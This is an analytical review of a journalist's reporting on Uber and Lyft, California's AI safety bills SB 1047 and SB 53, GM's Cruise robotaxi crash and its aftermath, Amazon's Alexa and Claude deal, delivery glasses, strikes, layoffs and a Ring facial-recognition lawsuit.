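In October 2021, Bensinger returned to his old beat and listed promises that Uber and Lyft had not kept. He wrote that they had promised self-driving cars everywhere "as soon as this year", cheap rides, profits, plenty of well-paid jobs, an end to private car ownership and flying cars. He pointed out that Uber had since sold its self-driving division and that car sales were rising again. He granted that the companies were useful, for example to people who would otherwise drive drunk.

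In a scornful reply, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Bensinger hostile to entrepreneurship. Its best argument was that giving drivers salaries and benefits, as California legislators had tried to require, would raise fares and reduce profits, so he could not consistently complain about pay, fares and profits at once. That would be a strong objection if he had been proposing a business model, but he was holding the companies to their own promises. If cheap rides, high pay and profits are so hard to combine, the companies should not have promised all three.

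The reply blamed regulators and "fear-mongers" for part of the delay in self-driving cars and said that bold promises take time. It made a better case that passengers had gained, since San Francisco's taxis had been scarce and often did not take credit cards. A 2013 study in San Diego also found that taxi drivers there earned a median of less than $5 an hour. So Uber and Lyft may well have improved on taxis, even though they fell far short of their promises.

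## Reuters reporting on AI, Amazon and driverless cars since 2022

At Reuters, Bensinger could no longer tell lawmakers what to do the way he had in his signed pieces at the Times. His clearest work on AI safety law is an August 2024 explainer on SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models.

### The California AI bill

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. Bensinger (2024) reported in *Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* that it would have required safety testing for many advanced models that cost more than $100 million to develop or needed a set amount of computing power. Developers would also have had to explain how they could turn a model off if it went wrong, hire outside auditors and give whistleblowers more protection. The state attorney general could have sued companies that didn't comply, particularly if there was a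 continuing threat, such as an AI taking over the power grid.

He did not say how much computing power would bring a model under the bill or what the tests had to look for, so readers can't easily judge how much the bill would have burdened developers.

The opponents he cited included Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, all California Democrats in Congress. They said the bill could drive developers out of the state and threaten open-source models, whose code anyone can use or modify. Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, and Meta and others feared that they would have to police what other people did with open-source models. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Wiener said the state had to act before AI became uncontrollable. Three well-known figures in AI also supported the bill: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI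 employee.

Reuters updated the article within days. The earlier version made the industry look more united than it was, and mentioned the AI company Anthropic only as an adviser on Wiener's amendments, which had removed a planned oversight committee and criminal penalties for perjury. By 27 August, Bensinger reported that Elon Musk backed the bill and that Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs but still found parts of it concerning or ambiguous.

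The full headline raised the question of why Big Tech companies, which want regulation, "oppose a California AI bill". Several outlets ran it in nearly the same words, so it probably came from Reuters, though an editor may have written it rather than Bensinger. It suggests that the companies were inconsistent. The article itself is more neutral and, if anything, presents the opponents' case more fully. Bensinger explained why OpenAI and Meta objected to the bill, but not why Hinton, Bengio and Kokotajlo supported it. He came close to judgment when he called the shutdown requirement "effectively a kill switch" and wrote that Wiener had revised the bill "to appease tech companies", but he made no recommendation.

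A company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, which could explain the apparent contradiction in the headline. But Bensinger had already reported remarks by Sam Altman that suggest a less flattering explanation. The day before OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive in November 2023, Altman said at an event that AI would not need "heavy regulation" for some time. He thought such rules would help once a model could do the work of a whole company, then a country, then the world. On that view, OpenAI could support regulation in general and oppose nearly any demanding law a legislature might pass soon.

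The remark appears in *In ousting CEO Sam Altman, ChatGPT loses its best fundraiser* (Bensinger, 2023), which Bensinger wrote the day OpenAI's board removed Altman. The board had said only that Altman was not "consistently candid", and Bensinger wrote mostly about money. He credited Altman with persuading Microsoft to commit $10 billion and with raising OpenAI's valuation from $29 billion to more than $80 billion in a year. The writing is looser than in his other Reuters stories ("benevolent wizard behind the curtain"), and one sentence covers both the fear that AI might take over the world and cheating in schools. He expected Altman's departure to badly hurt OpenAI's fundraising, but OpenAI reinstated Altman within days, so the prediction was never tested.

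Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The next year lawmakers took up SB 53, a milder bill that required reporting. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, wrote that AI companies still opposed it because they saw it as a first step toward heavier rules. OpenAI compared the bill to the state's 1970 environmental review law, which began as a simple requirement and led to years of lawsuits over building. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalize what it and other AI companies already did. Newsom signed it in late September 2025.

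The opposition to SB 53 makes the headline of Bensinger's explainer look fairer in hindsight. If the companies had objected only to the details of SB 1047, they should have found SB 53, a reporting law, much easier to accept.

### Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi unit of General Motors, carried passengers in cars with no driver, mostly in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 another car hit a woman there and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over, according to Fortune (2024). The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the accident as a side-on collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her along. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads and said the company had misrepresented their safety.

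Federal regulators had other concerns. Bensinger's report of 30 October, which Insurance Journal ran as *US Probes GM's Cruise Robocars Over Pedestrian Close Calls* (2023), described two videos that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had cited in a letter to Cruise. In one, a robotaxi steered toward a person walking a dog, then braked. In the other, a robotaxi narrowly missed four people in a crosswalk, two of them small children. Cruise replied that its cars had been tracking every pedestrian and that it had since improved its technology to give people more space. The claim about tracking isn't reassuring, because a car can track a pedestrian and still drive too close.

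In December Bensinger obtained two leaks from inside Cruise. The first was a transcript of a staff meeting on 5 December, at which Mo Elshenawy, the company's new president, said it had gone from an all-time high to an "all-time low". Bensinger reported in *Exclusive-New leader of GM's Cruise acknowledges 'all-time low' amid safety review* that Elshenawy said one employee had stopped wearing a Cruise jacket in public. Elshenawy also admitted that regulators did not much trust the company. Myles (2023), in *Cruise Chief Says Driverless Tech Needs Work to Match Human Capability*, highlighted a more substantial admission in Reuters' account of the meeting, that Cruise had taken the "wrong" approach to developing its cars. Cruise declined to comment.

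Eight days later, Bensinger and Shepardson (2023) reported a second leak in *Exclusive-GM's Cruise robotaxi unit dismisses nine execs after safety probe*. They had seen a memo announcing that nine people had left after an initial analysis of the accident and of Cruise's response to it. A Cruise spokesperson confirmed that the nine included the chief operating officer, the chief legal and policy officer, and the head of government affairs. Two of those three dealt with law and government rather than engineering, which suggests that Cruise was in trouble at least as much for what it had told regulators as for how its cars drove. Bensinger and Shepardson also reported that the company could face $1.5 million in fines for failing to disclose details of the accident.

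Both December stories left out the other car. The article on the dismissals accurately said that a Cruise vehicle had "struck and dragged" the woman, but readers would naturally assume that the robotaxi had started the accident.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, having invested more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM blamed the time and money needed and growing competition, and did not mention safety. A month later NHTSA (2025) closed its investigation of how the cars behaved around pedestrians. Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions, three with injuries, and in all five the car had taken evasive action. But the agency closed the case because Cruise had recalled the software in 950 vehicles and then shut down. The recall changed what a car did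 after a collision, so NHTSA never decided whether the cars in the two videos had been driving dangerously.

### Alexa and Claude

On the day OpenAI removed Altman, Bensinger also reported that Amazon was cutting several hundred jobs from the team behind Alexa, its voice assistant. Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge, told staff that Amazon was shifting its efforts toward generative AI, which can write text and software. In *Amazon.com to cut 'several hundred' Alexa jobs*, Bensinger (2023) referred to a Reuters report from that September in which insiders said Alexa had failed to keep up, and noted that Amazon had dismissed their accounts as "a few anecdotes".

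In August 2024, Bensinger reported in *Exclusive-Amazon turns to Anthropic's Claude for Alexa AI revamp* that a new paid Alexa would run mainly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because Amazon's own models weren't good enough. His sources, five people with direct knowledge of Amazon's plans, seem to have been right. One of them said early versions sometimes took six or seven seconds to reply. Amazon owned a minority stake in Anthropic but usually avoided relying on other companies' technology, so the choice was embarrassing. Its spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that Amazon started with its own models and used a variety of others, including those from partners.

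Bensinger's sources expected Amazon to release the service in October and charge $5 to $10 a month, though the article said the plans could change. A Bank of America analyst estimated that a tenth of Alexa's roughly 100 million active users might pay, which would bring in at least $600 million a year. Some Amazon workers doubted that customers would pay for Alexa on top of the $139 many already spent on Prime. Amazon unveiled the service, Alexa+, in February 2025 and included it in Prime at no extra cost.

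Whether Alexa+ runs "primarily" on Claude is still in dispute. CNBC reported in February 2025 that Claude was handling most questions. Amazon called that false and said its own model, Nova, had handled more than 70% of conversations over the previous four weeks, including complex ones, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities*. Amazon says its software sends each request to the model that suits it best, and that these models include Nova and Claude. Bensinger was therefore right that Amazon would turn to Anthropic, but "primarily" may have described the plan accurately in August 2024 and been out of date six months later, as Amazon's models improved.

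Amazon lists Reuters among the news organizations whose reporting Alexa+ draws on, which makes Bensinger's employer a partner of the company he covers. His stories about Amazon's layoffs in October 2025 and January 2026 didn't mention the partnership, but they had nothing to do with Alexa and were hardly favorable to Amazon.

### Drivers and the Teamsters

In November 2024 Bensinger, who had covered package delivery for the Journal, reported that Amazon was developing smart glasses for its delivery drivers. A small screen in one lens would show directions to the door, including which way to turn out of an elevator. Drivers would no longer need a handheld GPS device and could carry more packages. Amazon had spent $23.5 billion on shipping in the previous quarter, and by some estimates the last mile accounts for half the cost of delivering a package to a customer's door.

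According to five anonymous sources in Reuters' *Amazon developing driver eyeglasses to shave seconds off deliveries, sources say*, Amazon had struggled to make a battery that was light enough to wear all day and would last an eight-hour shift. Drivers might also find the glasses distracting or ugly, but many work for outside companies, so Amazon could require the glasses by contract. Bensinger added that if the glasses saved time, Amazon could ask drivers to visit more homes. He raised the same worry in his 2019 story on warehouse games.

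His sources thought the glasses might take years to perfect. Amazon showed them in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) credited Reuters with reporting their development 11 months earlier. As with Amazon Flex ten years before, his sources were right about the product, but this time they were too cautious about the timing.

A month after the glasses story, Amazon workers in several cities, including New York and Atlanta, voted to let the Teamsters union call strikes during the Christmas rush. Bensinger opened his Reuters analysis, *Amazon faces possible US strikes as Christmas looms* (2024), by writing that pressure was "building" on Amazon to negotiate. He gave no source for this, and his own reporting made it look doubtful. Amazon was challenging the constitutionality of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections. John Logan, a labor professor at San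 Francisco State University, told Bensinger that even a smaller strike could cause Amazon "some inconvenience", a modest claim for a union's main source of leverage. Logan also thought it might be the Teamsters' last chance to make an impact before the incoming Trump administration changed labor law.

Workers at seven Amazon facilities walked out on 19 December, the day Insurance Journal ran the article. The Teamsters said Amazon had ignored their deadline for contract talks, according to Fortune (2024).

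### Amazon's job cuts

His most consequential Amazon stories since then have been about office jobs. In July 2025 he reported that Amazon had cut at least hundreds of jobs at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business, a month after chief executive Andy Jassy warned that generative AI would shrink the workforce. Amazon confirmed the cuts but wouldn't give a number, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon's AWS cloud computing unit cuts at least hundreds of jobs* (2025). Bensinger and Singh (2025) reported that some employees learned of their dismissal from a morning email that also said their computers were being deactivated.

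On 27 October 2025 Bensinger reported, citing three people, that Amazon planned to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, nearly a tenth of its office workforce, starting the next day. Amazon declined to comment and then cut about 14,000, so for three months the figure looked far too high. On 22 January 2026, his Reuters article *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026) reported that a second round of about the same size was coming. Six days later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026), Amazon cut about 16,000 more, bringing the total to about 30,000.

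Amazon's reasons for the cuts are less clear. Bensinger (2025), in *Exclusive-Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate job cuts, sources say*, opened with Amazon's wish to save money and correct its overhiring during the pandemic. He then quoted Sky Canaves, an eMarketer analyst, who thought AI was probably making Amazon's office staff productive enough that it needed fewer of them. Two of his sources added that too few employees had quit over Amazon's order to return to the office five days a week. Some who lived too far away were being told that they had resigned and would get no severance. That detail is missing from the earlier version that ran as Allwork.Space's *Amazon To Lay Off Up To 30,000 Corporate Employees This Week* (2025), which, like the first version of the SB 1047 explainer, told readers less.

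Amazon has contradicted itself on the role of AI in its job cuts. In the January article, Bensinger noted that Amazon's October letter to staff tied the cuts to AI, but that Jassy later told analysts they were "not even really AI-driven". Jassy said the reason was "culture", by which he meant too many layers of management. Bensinger did not resolve the contradiction. Amazon sells AI, so it benefits from suggesting that the technology already replaces office workers, and its word alone is weak evidence that it does. Jassy's remark deserves somewhat more weight because it went against that interest, though he too might have had reasons to play AI down, such as the morale of the remaining employees.

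In July 2026 Amazon's job cuts reached the group that builds its AI. The group is named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*, reported that two of its leaders had already left: Rohit Prasad, who oversaw AGI, at the end of 2025, and David Luan, who ran its AGI Lab, in February. Bensinger relied partly on employees' posts in online forums. He could not learn how many people had lost their jobs, and Amazon wouldn't say. The company told reporters that it was concentrating on the projects that mattered most to customers, according to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026).

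### Ring and facial recognition

On 2 June 2026, Bensinger reported that Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, had sued Amazon because its Ring doorbell cameras at the homes of his friends and relatives had collected and stored images of his face. A Ring feature called Familiar Faces uses AI to recognize visitors and notify the camera's owner of their names. Owners choose whether to use the feature, and Sigwalt complains that nobody asks visitors for their consent. Amazon declined to comment.

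The article, which the Miami Herald ran as *Amazon's Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, first says that Sigwalt wants at least $5 million on behalf of everyone affected and later that the damages are unspecified. Both may be true, since federal courts generally take large class actions only when more than $5 million is at stake, and lawyers often name that sum just to qualify.

Much of the rest is about Ring's earlier troubles. In 2023 Ring paid $5.8 million to settle the Federal Trade Commission's allegations of privacy violations, including that a former employee had spied on female customers in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Amazon denied wrongdoing. In February 2026 a Super Bowl advertisement for a service that finds lost dogs through neighbors' cameras alarmed privacy advocates, who thought the same network could be used to watch whole neighborhoods. This history helps explain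 why people distrust Ring, but it has little bearing on whether Familiar Faces broke the law.
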